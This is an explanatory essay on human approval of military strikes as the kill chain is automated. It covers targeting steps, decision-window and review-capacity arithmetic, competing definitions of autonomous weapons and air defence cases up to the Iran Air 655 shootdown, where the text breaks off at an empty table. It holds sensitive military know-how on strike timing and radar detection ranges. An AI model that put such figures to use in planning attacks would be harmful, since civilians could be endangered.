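# Human approval of military strikes and the automation of the kill chain

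## The steps of a strike and the time each leaves for a human decision

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. People used to do most of the work at every step. Analysts searched images, staff officers matched weapons to targets, and a commander or a pilot approved the strike. Software now does much of the searching and matching, and some weapons can finish an attack after their operator has lost contact with them. Armed forces and their critics disagree about how this has affected a person's decision to approve or reject a strike.

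In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). But two months later Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, wrote that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead" in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute.

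The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The official was speaking of the Pentagon's own AI, and "critical operational decisions" could exclude some individual strikes. Carey was writing mainly about the front in Ukraine, and he allows that human approval remains where a drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and where the enemy does not disrupt communications. The Pentagon has not always taken the position it took in June. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then its chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

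Much of the dispute is over the word "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a target until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system, once activated, attacks without anyone approving the attack or being able to intervene. In practice, an operator who does nothing prevents the attack when in the loop but permits it when on the loop. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on these terms as legal categories. A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), would drop the terms because he thinks they confuse people about what US policy requires.

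### The case that there is time

In the strongest version of their argument, defenders of present practice claim that commanders in a conventional war, unlike those in a nuclear alert, nearly always have time to examine a strike and refuse it. They add that software gives commanders more time by taking over the slow clerical work.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that targeting is a command process. Analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides, while the machine sorts and ranks. He cites the US Army field manual *Army Targeting* (2023), which he reads as giving commanders the final authority to approve targets and decide how much risk to accept. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, quotes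 two retired generals with similar views. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his command collected far more information than its analysts could process and left much of it "on the floor". David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, and asks only that commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

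The next step is planning. Deliberate targeting covers known targets, and staffs plan and review these attacks hours to months ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or move during operations, so someone must decide quickly. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs normally plan deliberate attacks 72 to 96 hours ahead, and a headquarters usually handles five daily orders at once: one under assessment, one in execution and three in preparation. The commander of the joint force approves the planned missions, and authority to attack then passes to the crews who fly them. One person has therefore approved the strike days before the bomb falls, and another can still hold fire over the target, without either having to decide in seconds.

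In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Mark Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors US Army staffs in large exercises, reports that divisions (formations of many thousands of soldiers) all abandon the deliberate plan on the day of execution and strike whatever their sensors find. He attributes this partly to satellites and drones, which let a staff shift its attention by hundreds of kilometres almost at once, and partly to commanders who never believed in the plan. His evidence comes from exercises and from ground forces, so it may not apply to air campaigns. He also expects scarce munitions and long target lists to force more planning in a war against Russia or China. Still, anyone who claims that most targets are planned needs figures from an actual campaign, because doctrine only sets out what is intended.

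The remaining reason is that commanders stay responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and Lyngaas (2026) adds in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US law makes commanders answerable for lethal decisions without setting explicit limits on where AI may enter the chain. President Trump has also promised that a human would always make the lethal decision, according to Good Morning America (2026). But Carey accepts command responsibility too, and he still concludes that approval of each strike is finished. Responsibility determines who answers for a strike afterwards, and an officer can be fully answerable for a decision he had four seconds to make. Neither command responsibility nor a manual that names the approving officer can therefore support the claim about time, which has to be judged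 by how long the steps take and how many targets pass through them.

### One launcher, six steps

The Air Force manual breaks a dynamic attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (RUSI, 2026) observes that most people picture targeting as just the airstrike on a building. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves a shed, drives to a clearing, fires and drives off again. Iraqi crews did this with Scud missiles in 1991, and Fecteau recalls that they were often gone before American forces could strike.

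Finding the truck means detecting something that might be a target. By then, commanders have already chosen where the sensors look and which kinds of object matter most. A machine can now do the detecting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, picks out potential targets and moves them into a queue for military leaders to consider. He said the same job used to take people working across eight or nine separate systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that Central Command also ran Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Software of this sort is a decision support system, which gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. It also filters what people see, so a person may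 never look at a truck that the software passes over.

To fix the target, the staff must confirm that the truck is a launcher and locate it precisely enough to hit. Someone decides whether to pull a drone off other work for a closer look. Someone also estimates the window of vulnerability, the Air Force's term for the period in which an attack is possible. Software can compare reports from several sensors and show where they agree. An error here is serious because every later step uses the label "launcher" and the coordinates.

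Tracking means keeping the truck in view. Software can follow a moving vehicle, and a person decides whether the camera should stay on the truck or move to another target. If the sensors lose the truck behind a treeline, the staff has to fix its location again, and perhaps find it again first, which uses up time left for the strike.

The step that doctrine calls "target" requires most of the human judgment and can take the longest. Officers check the strike against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when forces may fire. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Machines are starting to do parts of this step too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when and what to strike, and predicts that it will soon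 do so without an operator in the loop. But the experts whom Lyngaas cites say that the technology is not ready to weigh how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher is worth, and that people should never hand that judgment over to it.

In the engage step, someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. This is the last chance for a person to refuse before launch. After launch, terminal guidance, software that steers a drone or missile in the last part of its flight, may take over and may also select the target. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators directed a Russian drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and the drone then picked out its specific target there, apparently propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians.

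Last, the staff assesses the result and decides whether to strike again. Software can help by sorting the imagery. But according to Odom, divisions do not record the damage from deliberate and dynamic strikes separately, so they cannot tell which type of strike caused it.

These steps overlap in practice. The Air Force advises commanders to run them in parallel when minutes count. An armed drone that spots the truck itself can find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may then go through the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process. The human decision can therefore come at different points, which underlies an objection by Annett and Giordano (2026), who argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval of a particular strike comes far too late in the process if it comes only when an AI system prompts for it. This is partly right for the launcher. The approving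 officer can refuse the strike, but by then the truck has been labelled, located and ranked, and he has little means of questioning what the earlier steps left out. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise treats the spread of AI into more military uses as more urgent than autonomy itself.

### The decision window

Two different shortages hide behind the complaint that people have no time. One concerns a single target that will soon be gone. The decision window is the time left for a person to decide after the machinery has taken its share:

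decision window = time the target stays exposed − (sensing + transmission + weapon flight)

Suppose the launcher stays in the clearing for ten minutes. Detecting and identifying it takes two minutes, sending the data and the order takes one, and the missile takes four to arrive. That leaves three minutes for every check a person makes in the target step. (These numbers are invented; real ones vary with the launcher, the weapon and the distance.) If the aircraft circles closer and the missile's flight takes two minutes, five minutes are left for the checks. If the flight still takes four minutes but the launcher's crew learns to leave after six, the missile arrives a minute too late even without any checks.

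When the window is negative, the missile arrives too late even if nobody reviews the strike, so removing the person gains nothing, though such cases are often mistaken for an argument against human approval. A review that fits within the window, such as a two-minute check in a three-minute window, does not make the missile late. The review loses the attacker a target only when the window is above zero but shorter than the review, as with a five-minute check in a three-minute window. The dispute over speed is about how many engagements are of this kind. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay on autonomous war, predicts that the side which waits for human approval before acting will lose. That may prove true of a battle made up mostly of such engagements, but it does not follow for a campaign against bridges and headquarters.

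Defenders of automation are right that it can give an officer more time to review a strike. If software cuts sensing from two minutes to ten seconds, he gains nearly two minutes. But his commanders decide whether he keeps that time, and they may prefer to fire sooner. According to the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, AI is expected to shorten the cycle from sensor to shooter and raise the tempo of operations. The Air Force warns that shortening the time for a decision adds risk because planners have less time to consider fuse settings or the direction of attack, and mistakes in either can cause the mission to fail or harm civilians.

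A commander can also let the chance to strike pass. The truck drives away, perhaps after firing, and the staff looks for it again the next day. People on his own side may die as a result, and the Air Force tells commanders to weigh the danger of missing a target against the danger of hitting it in haste. But a force can usually survive letting a launcher escape. Leaders warned of a nuclear missile attack may have only minutes before the warheads land, and they cannot let that deadline pass and try again the next day. This contrast accounts for much of the appeal of the claim that conventional war leaves time for approval.

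The contrast makes conventional war look better than it is in one respect, though. A large air campaign requires a staff to make thousands of decisions, each smaller than the one enormous decision that a handful of people face after a nuclear warning.

### Review capacity

That is the other shortage. Even if every target sat still for a week, a staff could examine only so many of them. Review capacity is the number of targets that the available people can properly examine in a given time, and the minimum follows from a short multiplication:

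review teams needed ≥ targets per minute × minutes per review

Two published figures give a sense of scale. In a sworn declaration that Schogol reports, Stanley stated that US forces had used AI in the Iran campaign to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is about 0.35 targets a minute, day and night. In Ukraine the Avengers system, which searches drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people then validate them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. That comes to about 1.2 a minute. Rounded up to whole teams on duty at any moment, the formula gives:

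| Rate of targets | 1-minute review | 5-minute review | 20-minute review | 60-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 1 team | 2 teams | 7 teams | 21 teams |
| 12,000 in a week | 2 teams | 6 teams | 24 teams | 72 teams |

These figures are minimums. Targets arrive in bunches, so a staff that only matches the average rate will build up a queue, and teams that work twelve-hour shifts need a second crew for each seat. The figures also do not show that anyone skimped on review. Staffs may have examined many of the 2,000 Iranian targets long before the first night, and Ukraine does not fire at everything that Avengers identifies. Planning ahead relieves this shortage, since reviewers can spend months examining targets that aircraft then strike in days. It is probably the best reason to believe that a large campaign can include real review, but it applies only to targets that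 the staff examined in advance and that have not changed since.

Capacity to handle dynamic targets, those that turn up on the day, looks limited. Odom writes that without outside help a US division can usually assemble only one team of intelligence analysts to develop them around the clock, and that the one officer who passes those targets on can handle only a limited number an hour. A lone team facing 2,000 targets in 96 hours would have just under three minutes for each, or fifty seconds at the rate of Avengers. Software increases this load before it reduces it, because the tools that process the unread intelligence Votel described turn it into candidate targets that people then have to check.

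Time for review can run short because a target will soon move or because too many targets are waiting. More reviewers will not keep a launcher in its clearing and a faster missile will not shorten the queue, but each shortage can produce the other's effects. If a launcher with a three-minute window waits four minutes behind other targets, the window closes before anyone has looked at it. A staff that falls behind can also catch up by looking at each target less closely. Cutting the review from twenty minutes to one reduces the number of teams needed from 24 to two, without breaking any rule, because an officer still approves every target.

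### A link and grounds for refusal

Human approval requires a working link to the weapon as well as enough time and staff. If a person steers or supervises the weapon in flight, the link must also carry images back to that person. According to Carey, jamming along the Ukrainian front routinely cuts this connection, and the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. A missile aimed at a fixed building needs a link only until launch, because the person has made the whole decision by then, but a drone sent to search for a target needs one until the end unless it is allowed to finish the strike without the operator.

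Carey concludes that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because it makes a machine's judgment look like a human decision. This fairly describes an operator at the front who approves a stream of machine-generated targets in seconds. Approval can still be worth having for a planned strike that analysts and lawyers at headquarters have examined for days, and such strikes are an ordinary part of war for a force like the American one.

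The fourth condition, after enough time, enough reviewers and a working link, is enough information to refuse a strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Military Times reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that in many cases the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said such challenges are hard because statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and because it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how the more complex systems reached a recommendation.

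An officer with little information will tend to agree with the screen. Even the defenders worry about something close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Fecteau, in Global Security Review, thinks the removal of the human is now a smaller danger than a kind of groupthink in which operators confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that faster targeting will make human judgment procedural rather than reflective. To reject a recommendation, an officer needs evidence from outside it, such as the original image and its date or a second source that might contradict it. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. For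 the truck in the clearing, the system could flag that the map shows a fire station next door. That would give the officer a reason to refuse, but reading it would take part of his three minutes.

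## Automatic, automated and autonomous weapons

How much an officer decides when he approves a strike depends partly on the weapon. He chooses the specific truck to attack when he fires a missile at one he has looked at. If he sends a drone to hunt for trucks, he has chosen a kind of target and an area to search, but which truck is hit depends on what the drone comes across.

An automatic weapon, in the sense used here rather than the one applied to machine guns, makes one fixed response to one trigger, as a mine does. An automated weapon runs several steps by preset rules, like a ship's gun that detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. "Automatic" and "automated" describe how a machine works, while "autonomous" describes what people have left undecided, so a weapon can be both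 automated and autonomous. People often treat the three words as levels on a single scale, which causes confusion.

### Six weapons compared

A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. A soldier locks a homing anti-tank missile onto one tank and fires, and the missile steers itself to the tank. Navies mount Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on ships as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself at objects whose speed and course fit preset limits. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area and dives onto a radar whose signal matches one in its library. The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance watches its video and locks onto a vehicle, and then the software takes over. Crews send another kind of drone to search an area for a class of vehicle, such as tanks, and it attacks whatever its software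 matches to that class.

The times and distances here are rough and vary by model.

| Weapon | What triggers the attack | Who chose the target | How long and how far it runs alone | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Weight | Nobody; a soldier chose the spot | Years, at one spot | Only by clearing it, unless it disarms itself |
| Homing missile | The operator's launch | The operator | Seconds to minutes, along its flight path | Usually not after launch |
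| Phalanx | A radar contact that fits preset limits | The gun, by rules people set | As long as the crew leaves it on, within a few kilometres of the ship | Yes, if the crew reacts within seconds |
| Harpy | A matching radar signal | The drone, from the radars switched on below | Hours, over a wide area | Not in the original design |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot's lock | The pilot | Seconds, over the last few hundred metres | Only while the link holds |
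| Area-search drone | An image that matches a class of vehicle | The drone | Minutes to hours, inside a boundary the crew drew | Only if it has a working link |

With both a homing missile and a drone with terminal guidance, a person looks at an object and chooses it, and the software only keeps the weapon pointed at it. The Harpy and the area-search drone both pick their own targets, although the Harpy detects radio signals with decades-old electronics and the drone needs image recognition. Phalanx also picks its own targets, but only close to a ship whose crew is on board and can see what it is doing.

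### What the definitions cover

The United States has the most detailed definitions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 reissue of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this keeps the 2012 definition. The category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon can therefore still count as autonomous when operators are monitoring it and can stop it. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that the earlier version did not use it either.

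A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank candidates, time the shot and steer itself, provided that the operator chooses the target. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a class of target or a particular model of tank. A drone that searches for any T-72 is therefore autonomous in American terms, even though its crew set it to look for T-72s.

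Some missiles find their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on the crew's tactics to maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends on how a missile is used as well as how it is designed. A missile fired at a lone warship on the open sea clearly qualifies, but it may not if the ship is in a crowded strait.

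The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons more broadly. According to Outlook India's summary, its definition covers any weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such weapons use sensors to detect heat, shape, movement or speed and compare the reading with a stored target profile. Even a landmine fits this definition, with a minimum weight as its target profile.

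The British Ministry of Defence describes an automated system as capable of complicated tasks but not complex decisions, and an autonomous one as able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. France uses a narrower definition, calling a weapon autonomous only if it can change its own rules of operation, particularly its rules for attacking targets, beyond the framework people set for it.

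| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside its scope | Autonomous | Too simple for either term |
| Homing missile | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Automated |
| Phalanx | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, if the pilot chose the object | Automated |
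| Area-search drone | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the crew can halt it | Autonomous | Probably automated |

The British column is partly guesswork because "complex" has no fixed meaning. Four of the six weapons are autonomous under the Red Cross definition, three under the American and possibly none under the British. A government using the British definition could therefore own all six and truthfully deny having an autonomous weapon, or support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any of them.

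The American total would also be four if the directive applied to mines, but it has excluded them since its first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). This is probably because other rules deal with them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines among the weapons covered by existing protocols to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

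### Where to draw the line

Among the six weapons, more advanced software does not always mean more autonomy, although many people assume it does. A drone with terminal guidance may carry far more advanced software than a Harpy, but the drone's pilot chooses the target, whereas the Harpy's crew does not. Anews adds that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

An old automatic weapon can involve less human choice than a modern one. A soldier who lays a mine chooses where it goes and how much weight sets it off, but not whom it kills or when. It will kill a farmer after the war as readily as an enemy soldier during it. The crew of an area-search drone chooses the class of vehicle to attack, the search area and the time, and the flight ends when the battery runs down. If the recognition software works, the result matches the crew's intentions much more closely than it would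 with a mine. But camouflage or an odd camera angle can fool the software, and the drone may then strike the wrong target many kilometres away, whereas an army can at least fence off a minefield.

Another proposal is to divide weapons by how predictable they are, but this doesn't distinguish the weapon's response from its result. A mine responds the same way every time, but nobody can predict its victim. The result also depends on where people use the weapon. A drone that hunts T-72 tanks is fairly predictable where only the enemy has them, but dangerous in Ukraine, where both armies do.

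Software that keeps learning raises a harder problem, because its responses can change. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts static systems, which developers can test against known scenarios before deployment, with systems that keep updating from new data in the field. Certification before deployment may no longer hold for a weapon that updates itself, and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. The article describes this as a future risk. The recent drone attacks it discusses did not, according to the article, involve weapons adapting to battlefield data.

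Predictability works better as a condition for using a weapon than as a way to define one. The Red Cross treats it as a condition and wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, but the condition is disputed. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a UN draft in 2026, along with a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets.

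Freedom to choose among targets comes closest to the American and Red Cross definitions. One way to measure it is to count the objects within the weapon's reach that fit its target profile. For a missile locked onto one tank, the count is one. A drone searching an area that contains a single tank does the same thing as the missile, but if the area contains thirty tanks, the crew has left the selection among them to the drone. The crew rarely knows the count at launch, and the count also depends on what one treats as the target. Operators reportedly chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the drone selected the propane tanks within it.

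*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case in which a weapon's classification can change in flight. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would answer for an unlawful strike if they did. The directive has no clear answer. Tan also treats it as uncertain whether a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" is specific enough, but this is less persuasive because the directive's glossary expressly rules out a general class.

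The scattered tanks also show why it matters how long ago a person last decided. Suppose a tank moves at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. The area in which it could be is

area = π × (speed × time)²

After 20 seconds, about as long as a drone might fly on terminal guidance, the area where the target could be is less than a tenth of a square kilometre. After 20 minutes it is about 314 square kilometres, because doubling the delay quadruples the area. Civilian traffic also moves, so the commander's knowledge of what else is in the area goes out of date too. The directive addresses this by requiring weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that fit their operators' intentions. If they can't, they must break off or ask for further input, though a drone without a link can only break off.

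The best way to sort the six weapons is by who chose the target, not by elapsed time alone. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a bridge, but a person chose the bridge, and it will still be there when the missile arrives. Elapsed time still matters because it affects how far anyone can rely on that choice.

### Whether an off-switch changes the category

An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), argues that the difference between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop is one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything that moves in its sector once a commander switches it on. The commander can also switch it off, but the entry still classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets on its own. The entry puts Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence in the same class, arguing that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales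 in comparison to the machine".

Part of this disagreement is about labels. The entry's example of an on-the-loop weapon is a rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has picked, which the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous. But the point about the switch holds whichever label is used. If a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres a second and the gun opens fire at two kilometres, the engagement lasts less than seven seconds. A sailor who needs five seconds to notice an error and press the switch can barely intervene. The same five seconds hardly matter for a drone that circles for two hours and has a link and the same switch, but there is no natural boundary between the two cases.

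Whether an operator can still call off a weapon after launch arguably matters, because the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A person who is watching and has a working link can do this, but someone who launched a drone with no receiver cannot, whatever he learns afterwards. This difference is physical, not a matter of degree. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it was fully autonomous. The reports that operators directed it to the petrol station can also be true if they set the destination before launch.

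Supervision also limits repeated mistakes. If a gun with a faulty target profile and plenty of ammunition fired at a wrong object every three minutes, it would make eighty mistakes in four unattended hours, whereas a crew could stop it after the first. This benefit does not apply to a drone that explodes on its first target, because an operator can prevent that mistake only by stopping the drone before impact.

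The directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous, much as the encyclopedia entry would, but exempts some of them from senior review, chiefly those that defend ships, bases and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The entry is persuasive about a single fast engagement, but it understates what a supervisor can do over a long watch or when new information arrives while a weapon is still in flight.

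### A chain with no autonomous weapon in it

All these tests apply to one weapon at a time. In the earlier example of the truck with the missile launcher, one program spots the truck in drone video and labels it. Another ranks it against other targets and assigns a missile, and a third sends the coordinates to the battery, whose missile flies to them. The first two programs are decision support systems, the third passes messages, and the missile does not select its target. If an officer has to press a key before the coordinates go out, a person has selected the target. If the software forwards them automatically, the same hardware forms a fully automated kill chain, in which nobody makes a decision between detection and firing.

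Human approval could also lose its meaning gradually. Commanders might approve strikes in advance on any launcher found in a given sector that night, or treat thirty seconds without an objection as approval. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, suggests at least some interest in moving this way. NDTV quotes it as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," whereas a person initiates them now.

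It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09 would cover such a chain. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which seems to exclude the programs. But a lawyer could argue that the linked parts together select and engage targets without an operator, and so form one autonomous weapon system. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", so the answer depends on how much of a network counts as a single system.

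In 2026, the meaning of "fully autonomous" became disputed outside specialist circles. Early in the year, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

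In their CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Mande want the new version of the directive to cover software. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether inside a munition or running as the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. This definition would cover the launcher chain. But they also say that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and could include a program that only proposes targets to an officer. They are also inconsistent about what counts as autonomous, writing that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

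Tan would keep the existing definitions and clarify them with worked examples. He agrees with much of the CSIS diagnosis. He expects autonomy to lie increasingly in networks of platforms, and he thinks it unclear how the definitions would classify software agents that plan and carry out several steps. Rewriting the definitions around software would close the gap sooner, but Tan's approach is less likely to cover programs that pose little danger. His approach would address the launcher chain only if the Pentagon chose that case as one of its examples.

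Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat decision support, "last mile targeting" by drones that lose contact with their operators, wholly autonomous engagements and swarms as separate kinds of system, because objections to one often do not apply to another. They are right, but reviewers who examined each part of the launcher chain separately could approve every part without asking who presses the key.

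The definition that UN experts agreed on in September 2026 fits the launcher chain better than the other wordings on offer. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The definition has no legal force yet. In November, states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

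## Air defence crews: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence is the part of conventional war most likely to leave no time for a person to approve or refuse a shot. A commander who misses the launcher in the clearing can look for it again the next day, but a missile attack on a ship can be over in half a minute, and a crew that fails to stop it may lose the ship. Navies therefore let some weapons fire by themselves decades before anyone put image recognition on a drone.

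### The missile at the horizon

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, so that the curve of the Earth hides them until late in their flight. A ship's radar can first see one at roughly

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. (The 4.12 allows for the air, which normally bends radar waves a little way over the horizon.) With a radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres up, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 290 metres a second, somewhat below the speed of sound, covers it in about 95 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes about 32.

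The decision window is shorter than that. Suppose, using invented figures, that confirming the contact and launching an interceptor together take ten seconds and that the interceptor averages 700 metres a second. The time left to decide then depends on how close the crew will let the missile come.

| Speed of the missile | Time to impact | Window for a hit 2 km from the ship | Window for a hit 10 km from the ship |
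|---|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 95 seconds | about 75 seconds | about 36 seconds |
| 850 m/s | 32 seconds | about 17 seconds | none |

Against the slower missile, an officer has time to check for a transponder reply, ask a colleague and still refuse. The faster missile leaves seventeen seconds, enough for little more than a look at the screen. If the captain wants to hit it at 10 kilometres, to leave some chance of a second shot, the time available for a decision is negative, and removing the human would not fix that. If four fast missiles arrive together and the captain accepts hits at 2 kilometres, one officer has about four seconds for each. US policy makes an exemption for defences against saturation attacks of this kind.

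Earlier detection gains more time than faster approval does. For a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away, and the slower missile needs more than 13 minutes to cover that distance. Ships also detect most aircraft sooner than sea-skimming missiles, because the aircraft fly higher. The formula gives a horizon of 87 kilometres for an aircraft at 900 feet, which is about the height and distance at which the US cruiser Vincennes first detected an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The crew involved in the best-known failure of human judgment in air defence therefore had minutes to decide.

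### Aegis and Phalanx

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. The captain decides in advance how much Aegis may do by itself. In the most manual setting, operators pick the target, assign a missile and order the launch. In a middle setting, the computer can pick the target and prepare the shot, but an operator must approve it. In the most automatic setting, the system fires at anything that meets preset limits on factors such as speed, height and direction, and the crew can only stop it from firing. The captain can therefore move the crew from being in the loop, where they approve each shot, to being on the loop, where they can only stop one, before any incoming missile appears. The automatic setting is useful on the open ocean but dangerous under a busy airway.

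Crews call the preset rules doctrine. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists several that Vincennes was running that day. One queried the transponders of ships and aircraft once a minute, starting 5 nautical miles out. Another labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner never climbed above 13,500 feet, so this rule could not have applied to it. An operator gave it a similar label by hand, because standing orders in the Gulf required crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

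Phalanx fires at whatever gets past the ship's missiles, but only if the crew has already switched it to automatic. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode and never fired, and 37 sailors died. In the 1991 Gulf War the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, which was in automatic mode, mistakenly fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radar, and some of its rounds hit the battleship Missouri. On the day Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was broken. The crew had set the other to automatic but with a "hold fire" command on.

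The deaths aboard USS Stark led to new rules of engagement for every American ship in the Gulf. The rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

### The seven minutes of Flight 655

The crew of Vincennes had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of some unusual Iranian operation over the 4 July weekend, and about a week earlier Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery began shooting at the boats at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. It was 27 minutes behind schedule and climbed along its usual airway towards the ships.

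The ship's computers recorded Aegis's data on the aircraft every second, and investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those tapes with what the crew remembered. The table combines the two, with distances converted to kilometres.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
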